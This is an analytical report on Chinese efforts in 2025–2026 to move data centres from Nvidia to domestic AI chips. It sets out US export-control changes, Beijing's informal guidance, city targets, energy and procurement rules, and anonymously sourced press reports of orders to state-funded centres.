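# China's push for domestic AI chips in data centres, 2025–2026

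## AI chips, US export controls and how Beijing gives instructions

In 2025 and 2026, Chinese authorities pressed data centres and technology companies to run AI on chips from Chinese suppliers rather than from Nvidia, the American company that leads the world market. They published some plans with numerical targets, but their strictest instructions are known only through press reports citing anonymous sources. Meanwhile, the United States repeatedly changed its rules on Chinese access to Nvidia chips. It stopped sales of one model in April 2025, promised that July to allow them again, opened the way to sales of a much stronger model in January 2026, and in November 2026 restricted the foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent Nvidia computing power. Chinese companies that bought Huawei chips in those two years may have done so because of Beijing's instructions or because US rules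 limited their access to Nvidia chips, and often for both reasons.

### What an AI chip has to do well

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models, which is mostly multiplying large grids of numbers. It does many thousands of simple multiplications at once, whereas a general-purpose processor handles a few complicated instructions at a time. The industry counts accelerators in "cards". A card is an accelerator with its memory, ready to go into a server.

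US rules measure a chip's speed by its "total processing performance" (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations it can do per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. Nvidia's H200, made for the world market, can do about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, for a TPP of roughly 15,800. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China to fit under US limits, can do about 296 trillion, for a TPP of roughly 2,400, less than a sixth of the H200's.

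How much that gap matters depends on what the chips are used for. To train a model, thousands of chips work for weeks through an enormous body of text, repeatedly measuring the model's errors and adjusting its billions of internal numbers (its parameters). The chips have to share their adjustments at every step, so a slow link between them leaves expensive processors idle. Training therefore depends on both fast chips and fast links.

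Inference, which means running the finished model for users, makes different demands on a chip, because the chip has to fetch the parameters from memory again for each word or part of a word in the answer. A model with 70 billion parameters of one byte each occupies 70 gigabytes. The H20's memory delivers about 4,000 gigabytes per second, enough to read the whole model 57 times a second; the H200's delivers about 4,800, enough for 69. When serving a single user, the H20 can therefore run at more than four-fifths of the H200's pace with less than a sixth of its arithmetic speed. Operators usually serve many users in one batch, however, so each reading of the parameters serves several answers and arithmetic speed matters again. Chips in this class get their memory speed from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which manufacturers stack in layers and place beside the processor. Nvidia's other recent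 product for China, the RTX Pro 6000D, uses ordinary graphics memory, which is much slower.

Software is the remaining obstacle to switching away from Nvidia. Programmers wrote most AI code first for CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, whose libraries have been tuned for years. Moving to Huawei's chips means adapting that code to Huawei's own software, replacing routines that have no equivalent, and checking that the results still match. A company that only runs a finished model, which is called inference, can do this once and benefit for months, but a team that trains new models changes its code all the time and has to keep repeating this work. Chinese chips would therefore probably enter inference first, even without government pressure. The number of cards sold is not enough to determine how many are used for inference and how many for training.

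### Who buys and who sells

The largest private buyers are Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance (the owner of TikTok) and Baidu. All four train their own models, run them in products with very large numbers of users, and rent computing power to others. China's state telecom companies, China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, buy for their cloud businesses, largely through tenders. Local governments also buy, often through companies they own. They pay for "intelligent computing centres", the official Chinese term for data centres built mainly for AI work, which they hope will attract industry.

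Younger AI companies such as Moonshot AI and MiniMax depend more on rented capacity. A Maybank analyst told Kok, Yew and Ng (*Jensen Huang is back*, 2026) that a shortage would put these companies in an awkward position because they would have to rent from their own rivals. Much of the rented capacity is outside China. An analyst at Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, estimated that overseas capacity makes up roughly 30% of the AI computing power available to Chinese firms.

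Huawei leads the domestic sellers with its Ascend line. Cambricon, which is listed in Shanghai, specialises in AI chips, and Hygon sells accelerators alongside general-purpose server processors. MetaX, Moore Threads, Biren, Enflame and Iluvatar CoreX are younger companies. T-Head and Kunlunxin belong to Alibaba and Baidu, two of the biggest buyers, which makes the sales figures harder to interpret. Alibaba's use of T-Head chips is weak evidence that it is obeying Beijing, because Google and Amazon also design AI chips for their own data centres without any government telling them to avoid Nvidia.

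"Domestic" means only that the seller is Chinese, so a domestic chip may contain Korean memory or a processor made in Taiwan. Despite the pressure, Nvidia still had 55% of China's AI chip market in 2025, according to the Hutong analyst who spoke to Kok and colleagues.

### What Washington allowed, and when

American efforts to keep advanced semiconductors from China go back to 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*. The controls on AI chips began on 7 October 2022. In a follow-up rule a year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, said again that it had imposed them because China wanted the chips for AI models that would help it surpass American military capabilities. The 2022 rule covered chips that combined high speed with fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded with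 the A800 and H800, which kept the speed but had slower links.

The bureau closed that route with an update that it announced on 17 October 2023 and that took effect on 17 November. It had concluded that the chips China could still buy could train models almost as well as the best chips, according to *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. The new rule dropped link speed as a criterion and relied on processing performance, in total and per unit of chip area. Officials would also review licence applications for China, and for Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, with a presumption of denial. Nvidia responded with the H20, which was slow at arithmetic but had faster memory than the H100, its 2022 flagship.

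The next restriction addressed memory. On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, or any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, link bandwidth or a combination of the two. It said it was worried that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. On 14 April officials added that the requirement would last indefinitely, according to Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, a Reuters report. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argued at the time that Tencent had already installed H20s in a facility for training a large model. If so, the chip's limited processing power had not confined it to inference.

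Three months later, in mid-July, Nvidia announced that the US government had reversed course and assured it of H20 licences, according to an Associated Press report published in Fortune (2025) on 15 July. Nvidia also introduced a "fully compliant" RTX Pro chip for China, which buyers came to know as the RTX Pro 6000D. The assurance was not itself a licence, and in late August Fortune (2025) still warned that Nvidia might have to wait to benefit from President Trump's offer to allow the sales in exchange for 15% of the revenue.

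In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, this time with the US government taking a 25% cut. The government collects this as an import tariff, which Trump proclaimed on 14 January 2026. The chips go from Taiwanese factories to the United States for inspection, incur the tariff on entry, and then continue to China. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) calls it debatable whether this route complies with the export control statute's ban on licence fees and the Constitution's ban on export taxes.

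The licensing change took effect on 15 January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is under both limits, but the conditions are heavy. An American laboratory must test the chips, exports of a product to China may not exceed half of its sales in the United States, and the Chinese customer must screen remote users.

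Chinese companies' operations abroad got no such relief. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed on 31 May 2026 that exporters still needed a licence to supply them with chips, a requirement that the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) traces to November 2023. But the requirement did not stop Chinese companies from renting time on servers owned by, for example, a Malaysian company, because the renter received no chips. Many obtained Nvidia computing power this way. Before the next rule, the Institute for Progress had projected that this rented capacity would grow from the equivalent of about one million H100s at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million at the end of 2027.

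On 16 November 2026 the bureau filed a rule to close this gap. The announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is dated 15 November. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press report, said the rule took effect immediately, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the effective date as 19 November, when the rule was published.

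The rule requires a licence for advanced chips anywhere in the world if the supplier knows they will go into a data centre that provides Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million TPP in total. That is about 760 H200s, a small installation for a company that trains large models. Data centres already above that threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule also adds licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts qualifying American companies there.

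It came too late to explain what Chinese firms bought in 2025 or most of 2026. Fear of something like it may have influenced those purchases, since Chinese companies were already rushing to secure overseas capacity in the days before it.

### Who gives instructions in China, and how

Several Chinese bodies can influence which chips a data centre uses. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, and its local branches approve or register large investment projects and review their energy use. A data centre that fails the energy review cannot start construction. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) writes industrial plans and technical standards, and it licenses companies that sell telecom, data-centre and cloud services. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) oversees data and network security, and companies that offer AI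 chatbots to the public must register their models with it. State-owned companies also answer to a commission that supervises state assets, and the Communist Party chooses their senior managers.

Customs officers can stop a chip at the border even if the buyer wants it. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that China admitted H200s in 2026 only in limited numbers, under case-by-case import licences.

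These bodies can give instructions publicly. In May 2023 the CAC published a decision that products of Micron, an American maker of memory chips, had failed a security review and that operators of critical infrastructure must stop buying them.

Unpublished guidance, which leaves no official text, is known in China as window guidance. The term comes from central banking, where officials informally told commercial banks how much to lend and to whom. An official may phone a company or call several companies to a meeting. Asking a company to explain why a domestic chip would not meet its needs can serve as an instruction if the company knows which answer the official wants. Some orders are written down but hardly circulate. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that officials had shown state companies "Document 79", a 2022 order to replace foreign software, without letting them make copies.

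This method lets the authorities tighten or relax an instruction within days, apply it to one company but not another, and avoid giving foreign governments a document to use in a trade dispute. Companies have little legal recourse because, under a 2018 interpretation by the Supreme People's Court, Chinese courts do not hear suits against "administrative guidance".

Companies comply because the same officials control other approvals they need. A cloud company that ignores a request about chips will soon need approval for a data centre or registration for a new model, and officials can stall that application without mentioning chips. Chinese executives remember what happened to the ride-hailing company Didi. According to press reports, the CAC urged it in 2021 to postpone its share listing in New York. No published order forbade the listing, and Didi went ahead on 30 June. Two days later the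 CAC opened a security review, then had Didi's app removed from app stores, and in July 2022 it fined the company about 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) for breaches of data law.

Compliance can still be partial. An unwritten instruction has no exact scope, so a company can read it narrowly, ask for an exception, or move the work to a data centre abroad. Such instructions are also hard to report accurately, because sources usually know only what one official told one company, and one source may recall a ban where another recalls advice. A report that several companies received the same instruction in the same week is much stronger evidence than a single account, and a later change in chip orders is stronger still.

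### Two pressures in the same direction

American export controls limit the supply of Nvidia's chips in China, while guidance from Beijing discourages companies from buying them. Both push buyers towards Huawei and its domestic competitors. This side effect of the controls was foreseeable from the start. When the Bureau of Industry and Security invited comments on its 2022 rule, a member of Congress forwarded a constituent's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would replace American ones.

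CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* gives three reasons why Chinese companies switch to local suppliers: they want protection against future controls, they are responding to government mandates and prodding, and local products have become more competitive. The list refers to older, simpler types of chip, but all three reasons could apply to AI accelerators, and a company can place a single order for them all. *China’s AI Chip Industry Takes Root* treats Beijing's turn against American chips as a response to Washington's restrictions. That may be accurate history, but it doesn't establish how much Beijing's guidance itself changed purchases. The guidance's effect is the difference between what companies bought and what they would have bought under the same US rules without it.

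Nobody can observe that second quantity, but the timeline of US policy helps because Washington changed its position several times, and some periods are more informative than others.

| Period | What US rules let Nvidia sell to mainland China | What a shift to domestic chips would suggest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late 2023 to 8 April 2025 | H20, no licence needed | Guidance, hedging or preference, since the H20 was on offer |
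| 9 April to mid-July 2025 | H20 only with a licence | Little about guidance; the US rule could explain it alone |
| Mid-July 2025 to 14 January 2026 | H20 with a promised licence; RTX Pro 6000D without one | A Chinese cause, above all for the RTX Pro 6000D |
| From 15 January 2026 | H200 too, case by case and with a 25% tariff | Either government, since both restricted the chip |

The third period looks like the best test, but it is imperfect because a company that had seen the H20 become unavailable overnight in April 2025 had good reason to order from Huawei in August, whatever Beijing told it. The fourth period is even harder to interpret. In August 2026 Nvidia told investors that the Chinese government had restricted sales of the H200s it had US licences to sell, and in the same passage it reported a $0.4 billion charge because demand for the chip had diminished. When Nvidia stopped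 these shipments in November, its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, did not explain why, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters article reprinted by Ya Libnan.

The United States restricts exports to China of AI chips and of the equipment and memory that Chinese chipmakers need. These controls raise demand for domestic chips while limiting how many can be made, so a company that wants to follow Beijing's guidance may find none to buy.

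Comparing buyers avoids some of these problems. A state telecom company and a private cloud company in the same city face nearly the same American rules at any given time. If the telecom company buys Huawei cards and the cloud company buys Nvidia's, export controls are unlikely to be the reason, although the two may also want the chips for different work. Similarly, if a single company fills its Chinese data centres with domestic chips but rents Nvidia's in Malaysia, that suggests it wanted more Nvidia chips at home. The dates in the table are needed to tell whether the American or the Chinese government prevented this.

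## What published Chinese rules and plans say

By early 2024 Chinese cities were publishing numerical targets for domestic AI chips, while Chinese companies could still buy Nvidia's H20 without an American licence. The earliest targets may well be a reaction to the US controls of 2022 and 2023, but they cannot be a reaction to the loss of the H20 in April 2025. The national energy rules for data centres, the national government procurement rules and the computing chapter of the 2026–2030 five-year plan contain no required share of domestic AI chips. Press reports later described a nationwide 50% rule and a draft plan with an 80% target, but the authorities have published neither.

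### City targets

In March 2024 Shanghai's communications administration and 11 other departments issued a plan for the city's AI computing. More than 50% of the computing chips in newly built intelligent computing centres were to be domestic by 2025, according to a summary by SMM (2024), a Chinese market-data company. The target did not cover cards already running in older centres, so the city could meet it without removing any Nvidia cards. IBS Electronics' *Shanghai Accelerates the Localization Deployment of Intelligent Computing Chips* (2024) reported that the plan also aimed for more than 30 EFLOPS of AI computing by 2025. One EFLOPS is a billion billion arithmetic operations per second.

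Tianjin's target, which the city government issued on 18 July 2024, is broader. By 2026, domestic products are to make up more than 60% of the computing chips in use across all the city's computing centres, old and new, according to the full text on Laoyaoba, a Chinese news site for the chip industry. The plan does not define a computing chip, but its list of the core types begins with the general-purpose central processor (CPU). If CPUs count, a data centre could raise its domestic share by replacing its servers' CPUs with domestic ones while keeping its Nvidia accelerators. Tianjin assigned most of the plan's tasks, including an aim of 10 EFLOPS of AI computing, to named bureaus, but it made nobody responsible for the 60% target and set no penalty for missing it.

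On 24 April 2024 Beijing's municipal economy and information technology bureau and the local communications administration issued a plan for the city to be able, by 2027, to build intelligent computing centres that are 100% "self-controllable". This term (*zizhu kekong*) usually refers to technology that foreign suppliers cannot cut off. China Policy's *Beijing is stepping up AI hub ambitions* summarised the target as "100 percent domestic" AI infrastructure, which is a much stronger claim. The plan's target is only the ability to build such centres, so Beijing could meet it with one demonstration project and use Nvidia cards in all its other centres.

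In January 2026, Beijing city officials announced that the city aims to have about 200,000 petaflops (200 EFLOPS) of total computing capacity by 2027, with some of the large clusters to be built in neighbouring Hebei and Tianjin (China Daily, 2026). Under its own plan, Tianjin will prepare its Wuqing district to absorb Beijing's overflow demand for AI computing. Chips in a Wuqing cluster count towards Tianjin's target even when a Beijing company uses them.

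Other places set no number for self-controllability in their overall aims. Shenzhen's plan for 2024–2025 aimed for 25 EFLOPS of AI computing but only a "marked" improvement in self-controllability. Sichuan province's plan for 2024–2027 aimed for 40 EFLOPS of total computing power and a "substantial" improvement in self-controllability.

Shanghai raised its ambitions on 24 March 2025, when the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization issued *上海市关于促进智算云产业创新发展的实施意见（2025-2027 年）* (2025), a set of "implementing opinions" on AI cloud computing. They said the city would "strive" to reach 200 EFLOPS of AI computing by 2027, with more than 70% of it self-controllable. The city government had approved the text, and the commission told district governments, city departments and "relevant units" to carry it out, but the text did not tell any company what to buy.

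Shanghai did not define "self-controllable" either. A Chinese company's chip might qualify because the seller is Chinese, or fail because it contains Korean memory that Washington can block. The opinions also encourage foreign cloud companies to set up in Shanghai. They support local cloud companies that want to explore building AI computing facilities overseas. The city was therefore promoting domestic chips at home while supporting expansion overseas, where many Chinese companies use Nvidia chips.

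### What 70% of 200 EFLOPS would require

Seventy per cent of 200 EFLOPS is 140 EFLOPS, which leaves a little under 60 for everything else. How hard the target is to meet depends on what Shanghai had already installed. The city previously aimed to exceed 100 EFLOPS by the end of 2025, according to Wallstreetcn's *Shanghai* (2024). Suppose it reached exactly 100 and operators retire nothing before 2027. If half of that was self-controllable, 90 of the next 100 EFLOPS must be too. If the starting share was 40%, all of the next 100 must be. If it was 30%, the city would also have to replace about 10 EFLOPS of foreign chips to meet the target at 200 EFLOPS.

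The result also depends on the size of the numbers the chips process, because most AI chips can do about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. The Shenzhen municipal government's *深圳市算力基础设施高质量发展行动计划（2024-2025）* specifies 16-bit numbers for AI computing, but Shanghai's opinions don't specify a size. 60 EFLOPS is equivalent to about 405,000 H20s or 61,000 H200s if counted in 16-bit operations, and half as many of either if counted in 8-bit operations.

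The same purchases can produce very different domestic shares depending on whether the share is of chips in new centres, all chips or total computing power. For example, a city might have an old centre with 10,000 Nvidia cards and open a second with 7,000 domestic cards and 3,000 from Nvidia. Each domestic card can do 800 trillion 16-bit operations per second, roughly the rating of Huawei's Ascend 910C. Nvidia's H20 can do 148 trillion and its H200 about 989 trillion.

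| Target | Domestic share if the Nvidia cards are H20s | Domestic share if they are H200s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shanghai 2024: over 50% of chips in new centres | 70% (met) | 70% (met) |
| Tianjin 2024: over 60% of chips in all centres | 35% (missed) | 35% (missed) |
| Shanghai 2025: over 70% of total computing power | 74% (met) | 30% (missed) |

The H20 is so slow at arithmetic that a city can own a great many of them and still report that most of its computing power is domestic. The H200 is much faster, so each one adds more to the foreign share. Officials who have to meet a target for the domestic share of computing power therefore have more reason to worry about H200s than about H20s, even if companies buy fewer of them.

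### Subsidies and building approvals

On 28 July 2025, Shanghai added construction support of up to 10% for projects that deploy "self-reliant" AI computing facilities. The offer appears in the commission's *上海市进一步扩大人工智能应用的若干措施* (2025), a list of measures to spread the use of AI. If the percentage applies to the whole cost, an operator building a centre for 1 billion yuan ($140 million) could receive up to 100 million yuan. The city again did not define "self-reliant".

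In a larger and better-defined part of the programme, Shanghai set aside 600 million yuan for vouchers that help companies rent AI computing power, with no condition on where the chips come from. The city pays up to 30% of the rent, and small young companies can receive up to 100% for as long as a year. The rules as written would let a start-up use a voucher to rent Nvidia cards. The city favoured domestic chips only when it subsidised construction, which suggests that it did not want to slow its AI companies down for the sake of its chipmakers.

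Beijing's 2024 plan also offered support to companies that buy self-controllable AI chips. The South China Morning Post's *Beijing to push subsidies for local firms to buy China-made chips* described the text as a draft and reported that the payment would be proportional to the investment, though the city did not disclose the amount. Without a rate, it is impossible to tell whether the subsidy could change buyers' choices. Even Shanghai's 10% rate would probably matter more to an operator that rents out capacity than to a company that would have to rewrite its training code.

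Planning approval gives officials another way to influence private builders. The Shanghai commission's *上海市智算中心建设导则（2025 年版）* (2025) introduced construction guidelines for intelligent computing centres on 9 January 2025. Companies applying to build a centre must follow the guidelines when choosing its size, purpose and technical design, and must strictly comply with the city's management requirements. The covering notice lists AI infrastructure architecture and "security and reliability" among the topics but does not mention a share of domestic chips. Two months later, the implementing opinions promised important centres priority for energy quotas. Neither document shows that officials brought up chips while reviewing applications, although an official with a 70% target to reach can easily do so.

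### The 2025 computing census

The authorities needed to know the current domestic percentage before they could enforce a required one. On 17 April 2025, Shanghai's Commission of Economy and Informatization told telecom operators, data-centre companies and cloud companies to take part in a national census of computing power. The NDRC, the MIIT and the National Data Administration had ordered the census, according to the commission's *上海市经济和信息化委员会关于开展本市算力摸底工作的通知* (2025).

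Companies had to list the centres they had built, were building or planned to build. For each one, they reported the investment, computing power, energy efficiency, how full it was, the number of chips and the share that were domestic. The figures had to be current as of the end of 31 March 2025. Companies had until 22 April, five days after the date of the notice, to deliver two stamped paper copies and a USB stick. In principle, they could not correct their figures later, and the commission forbade them to disclose the data to anyone.

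The MIIT had run a more routine survey three months earlier. For that survey, Shanghai asked operators of centres with more than 100 standard racks to update their entries in an online register. The commission's notice, *上海市经济信息化委关于开展 2024 年本市算力资源摸底工作的通知* (2025), did not mention where chips came from.

The official purpose of the April census was to plan the location of data centres and match supply with demand. The census also asked about the domestic share, which shows that national officials were tracking the figure months before the press reported orders to replace foreign chips. But the question was not an order to raise the share, and any government worried about US controls would want to know how exposed its data centres were.

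The census recorded what Chinese operators owned or planned nine days before Washington restricted the H20, which makes it a useful baseline. A second census on the same form would show how much the domestic share rose afterwards, but not whether Chinese or US policy caused the rise. Outsiders do not have the company figures from the first census because of the confidentiality rule.

### Energy rules and the H20

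The national rules with the clearest power to stop a project concern electricity. They appear in *数据中心绿色低碳发展专项行动计划*, an NDRC-led government plan for greener data centres from July 2024. The plan calls for strict energy reviews of new projects and sets two kinds of efficiency requirement.

The first applies to the building and limits its power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is the total electricity a data centre uses divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses. A PUE of 1.25 means that cooling and other overheads add 25%. By the end of 2025, new and expanded large centres were to reduce their PUE to 1.25, and those in the national computing hubs to 1.2. These limits have little to do with the brand of chip, because a centre full of inefficient processors can have an excellent PUE if it has good cooling.

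Under the second, new and expanded data centres should use servers that reach at least the "energy-saving" level in two technical standards, one of them the national standard GB 43630-2023. The National Development and Reform Commission's *关于发布《重点用能产品设备能效先进水平、节能水平和准入水平（2024 年版）》的通知* (2024) lists this as the middle of three levels for energy-hungry products and extends the system to servers and data centres. The green data-centre plan does not mention AI accelerators.

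In March 2025 the Financial Times reported that the NDRC was advising companies to use chips that met strict efficiency requirements in new and expanded data centres, and that Nvidia's H20 did not meet them. The newspaper had seen documents, according to Harici's *Beijing’s energy rules threaten Nvidia H20 chip sales in China*, a detailed summary of its report. The NDRC had introduced the rules in 2024 but had not enforced them strictly, and they had not yet reduced H20 sales. Some companies got around them by replacing older chips in existing facilities with H20s. Companies that broke the rules risked inspections and fines. Nvidia had prepared changes to the H20 that would satisfy the NDRC but would probably make the chip less competitive.

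The published plan partly supports the newspaper's account, since it comes from the same agency and year and covers the same new and expanded centres. But it sets a standard for servers, while the newspaper described one for chips. The agency may have applied the plan to chips in an unpublished document, or the chip requirement may be a separate instruction.

The H20 is less energy-efficient than the H200 in arithmetic but more efficient in memory speed, which matters more for much inference. At maximum power (400 watts for the H20 and 700 for the H200), the H20 does about 0.7 trillion 8-bit operations per second per watt, against 2.8 trillion for the H200. This gap is largely a result of US policy, which limited the H20's arithmetic speed. The H20's memory moves 10 gigabytes per second per watt, against about 7 for the H200. An efficiency rule based on arithmetic would therefore count heavily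 against the H20 even if no official intended to exclude Nvidia. The Financial Times's sources did describe such an intention, though, and said the regulator had also been quietly discouraging large technology companies from buying the chip.

### The procurement preference

Since 1 January 2026, Chinese public bodies comparing bids in government procurement have had to deduct 20% from the price of domestic products when they compete with non-domestic ones. The buyer still pays the full price. The rule is set out in the General Office of the State Council's *国务院办公厅关于在政府采购中实施本国产品标准及相关政策的通知* (2025), dated 28 September. It allows a domestic product to win at a price almost 25% higher than that of an otherwise equal imported one. For example, a domestic server offered at 120 million yuan is assessed at 96 million and beats an imported one at 100 million.

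Under China's government procurement rules, a product counts as domestic if it is made in China, which differs from what "domestic" means in debates about AI chips. Assembly qualifies if it turns the parts into a new product with a different name and use, but repackaging or relabelling does not. The finance ministry will eventually require a minimum share of Chinese-made components for each type of product, but until it does, production in China is sufficient. The Ministry of Finance and Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *关于贯彻落实《国务院办公厅关于在政府采购中实施本国产品标准及相关政策的通知》的意见* (2025) confirms that goods made in China's bonded zones qualify and that foreign-owned manufacturers receive equal treatment.

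On this definition, a server assembled in China around imported Nvidia cards would appear to qualify for the 20% advantage, but a card that a Chinese company designs and has made and finished in Taiwan would not. The server could stop qualifying once the ministry sets the minimum share of component costs that must come from China, since accelerators account for much of an AI server's cost. The ministry has five years to set these requirements, and each will come with a transition period of three to five years.

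The State Council also forbids buyers to specify a brand or exclude suppliers because of their owners' nationality. Buyers may still refuse imports in some purchases. *关于贯彻落实政府采购本国产品标准及政策有关事项的通知* (2026), from the Shanghai Municipal Finance Bureau and Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization, for example, applies the price advantage to purchases with and without imported bids. But a published order telling public bodies to choose Huawei over Nvidia because Huawei is Chinese would conflict with the State Council's text, which is a possible reason for giving such an order privately.

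The preference also applies to only a small part of the market. Government procurement law covers state bodies, public institutions such as universities, and publicly funded organisations. It does not cover purchases by Alibaba or, in general, by state-owned companies such as China Mobile. Because of these limits, and because it began only in 2026, the preference cannot explain what the big cloud companies bought in 2025.

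### Fewer numbers in the plans to 2030

The five-year plan for 2026–2030, which Hubei Daily (2026) printed on 14 March, has a short section on computing facilities. The government wants to speed up work on a self-controllable system of hardware and software and to study the case for building very large AI clusters. It also supports public purchases of computing services. Although the plan is the highest-ranking of these documents, its computing chapter has no target for domestic chips. A later passage on international cooperation proposes exploring "offshore computing facilities", so Beijing, like Shanghai, has endorsed some computing abroad.

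New city plans also set no numerical target for domestic chips. Chinese plans often label their indicators either "expected", meaning the government hopes to reach them largely through the market, or "binding", meaning it has committed to reaching them. *上海市“数字上海”建设“十五五”规划* (2026), a digital development plan dated 28 July 2026 from the General Office of the Shanghai Municipal People's Government, has 11 indicators. The only binding one concerns blockchain, and the only one for AI data centres is an expected PUE below 1.2. The Beijing municipal government's plan for advanced industry has 17 indicators, and the two binding ones concern industrial carbon emissions and energy use. The city promises greater self-controllability but does not say how it will measure it.

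The cities have not necessarily given up on domestic chips. Both plans cover far more than computing, and Shanghai's 70% target runs until 2027. Officials may also see less need for a public target if they can give instructions directly, or they may want to avoid setting one that Chinese chipmakers cannot supply enough chips to meet.

The published texts are good evidence of what officials wanted, how they defined it and, in Shanghai's case, what they would pay for, but not of what data centres did. Neither Tianjin's plan nor Shanghai's 2025 opinions require anyone to publish the share achieved, and a city could reach its target because US controls had removed the alternative to domestic chips. The published record would also omit a restricted order like Document 79.

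## Reported orders to publicly owned and state-funded data centres

Between August 2025 and June 2026, the press reported four national measures that go further than anything the authorities have published. They concern data centres that the state owns or helps pay for, and public bodies that buy from official lists. All four reports relied on anonymous sources, and other outlets often repeated them without the doubts expressed in the original reports.

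### A 50% rule for public computing centres

In August 2025 the South China Morning Post reported that publicly owned computing centres across China had to get more than half of their chips from Chinese producers. It traced the rule to Shanghai's 2024 target for new centres. PC Gamer's *China has reportedly told its data center operators to source more than 50%…* (2025) attributes the claim that this target had become mandatory nationwide to one adviser in the data-centre industry. 羅昀玫 (2025), summarising the same report for the Taiwanese financial site cnyes, credited several industry insiders and wrote that the rule had become national early in 2025. That summary also dates Shanghai's plan to 2023, a year too early, so its other dates may be unreliable.

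If the rule dates from early 2025, it came before Washington restricted the H20 that April, so it could not have been a response to losing the chip. The April census, which covered each centre's domestic share, is consistent with the early date but does not confirm it.

Some public centres probably already used more than 50% domestic chips. A former manager at the AI company SenseTime said that government-built centres often had to use domestic hardware and software together, according to the South China Morning Post's *China sees glut of AI data centres* (2024). Companies that wanted to train or use foreign models therefore had to find Nvidia cards elsewhere. In May 2024 the north-eastern coal-mining city of Jixi signed a deal for a 14 billion yuan data centre with only Chinese suppliers, so a 50% minimum would not have affected that project.

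Under the reported 50% rule, a public centre buying 10,000 cards could still order 4,999 from Nvidia, but it would then have two kinds of chip that cannot easily share work. A consultant quoted in 羅's summary said engineers at most data centres lack the skills to adapt and tune models as specialist firms do. A small centre might find it simpler to buy only domestic cards, which could push the domestic share well above 50%.

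Retellings soon made the rule sound broader. OODA Loop's *China mandates domestic firms source 50% of chips from Chinese producers* opened with "all domestic data centers" and mentioned publicly owned firms only two sentences later. A longer article with the same wording, 3DTested's *China mandates domestic firms source 50% of chips from Chinese producers*, did the same, and PC Gamer left out public ownership altogether. Readers of only these versions could mistake Alibaba's purchases of domestic chips for compliance with a rule that, as first reported, did not apply to the company.

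### The November 2025 order

On 5 November 2025, Reuters' *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centers, sources say* (2025) reported a much stricter order. It cited two people who said that new data-centre projects with any state funding could use only domestic AI chips. Regulators had given the instructions "in recent weeks".

The sources said that projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign chips they had installed and cancel plans to buy more, while the authorities would decide case by case on projects that were further along. Reuters did not mention any instruction for centres that were already finished.

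A hypothetical data centre project received a small city subsidy and planned to install 10,000 Nvidia H20s. It is 20% built, with 500 cards installed and 9,500 on order. Under the reported order, its owner would have to remove the 500 cards, cancel the other 9,500, and then find domestic replacements, shrink the project or abandon it.

The other data centre is 60% built, with 6,000 Nvidia cards installed and 4,000 on order. Officials could let the owner finish with Nvidia cards, require domestic ones for the last 4,000, or have all 10,000 replaced, making the domestic share 0%, 40% or 100%. The sources gave no criteria for choosing between these options. Until officials decide, the owner would take a risk by accepting more Nvidia cards, so the officials' order could delay purchases that they eventually approve.

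It is also unclear what "30% complete" measures. Chips are usually the largest cost of an AI data centre and arrive late in construction. A centre with a finished building but no chips might be 90% complete by construction work but less than 30% by spending.

Proof that operators had removed installed chips as instructed would be the best evidence that the Chinese order had an effect of its own. American export controls can stop deliveries, but they give operators little reason to remove chips that already work. Reuters did not describe any centre that had removed chips. Its example was a facility in a north-western province where construction had not started. A private technology company was developing the facility with some state funding and had planned to equip it with Nvidia chips. One of the two sources said the project was on hold because of the order.

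A suspended project is weaker evidence than a removed card because Chinese data-centre projects were already failing for other reasons. In an earlier investigation, carried by Malay Mail (2025) in July, Reuters counted more than 100 cancellations over the previous 18 months, compared with 11 in all of 2023. Local governments were increasingly worried about whether the centres would pay off. The source blamed the order for the north-western suspension, but Reuters did not name the project, so outsiders cannot check whether it had other problems.

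The order reportedly covered Nvidia's H20 and two stronger chips, the H200 and the newer B200. The US government barred both stronger chips from China at the time, but Reuters reported that they were widely available there on the grey market. The order could have stopped state-funded projects from buying these smuggled chips, which US controls had failed to do. It would also have removed H20 customers whom Nvidia hoped to win back under the US licences it had been promised.

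Reuters' sources did not know whether the order applied nationwide or only in certain provinces, and did not identify the body that issued it. The CAC and the NDRC did not respond to Reuters' questions. eWeek's *China Blocks Foreign AI Chips in State Data Centers* (2025) nevertheless opened by stating that the government had ordered "all new data center projects" with state funding to comply. Free Malaysia Today reprinted the Reuters story as *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres*, dropping "sources say" from the headline.

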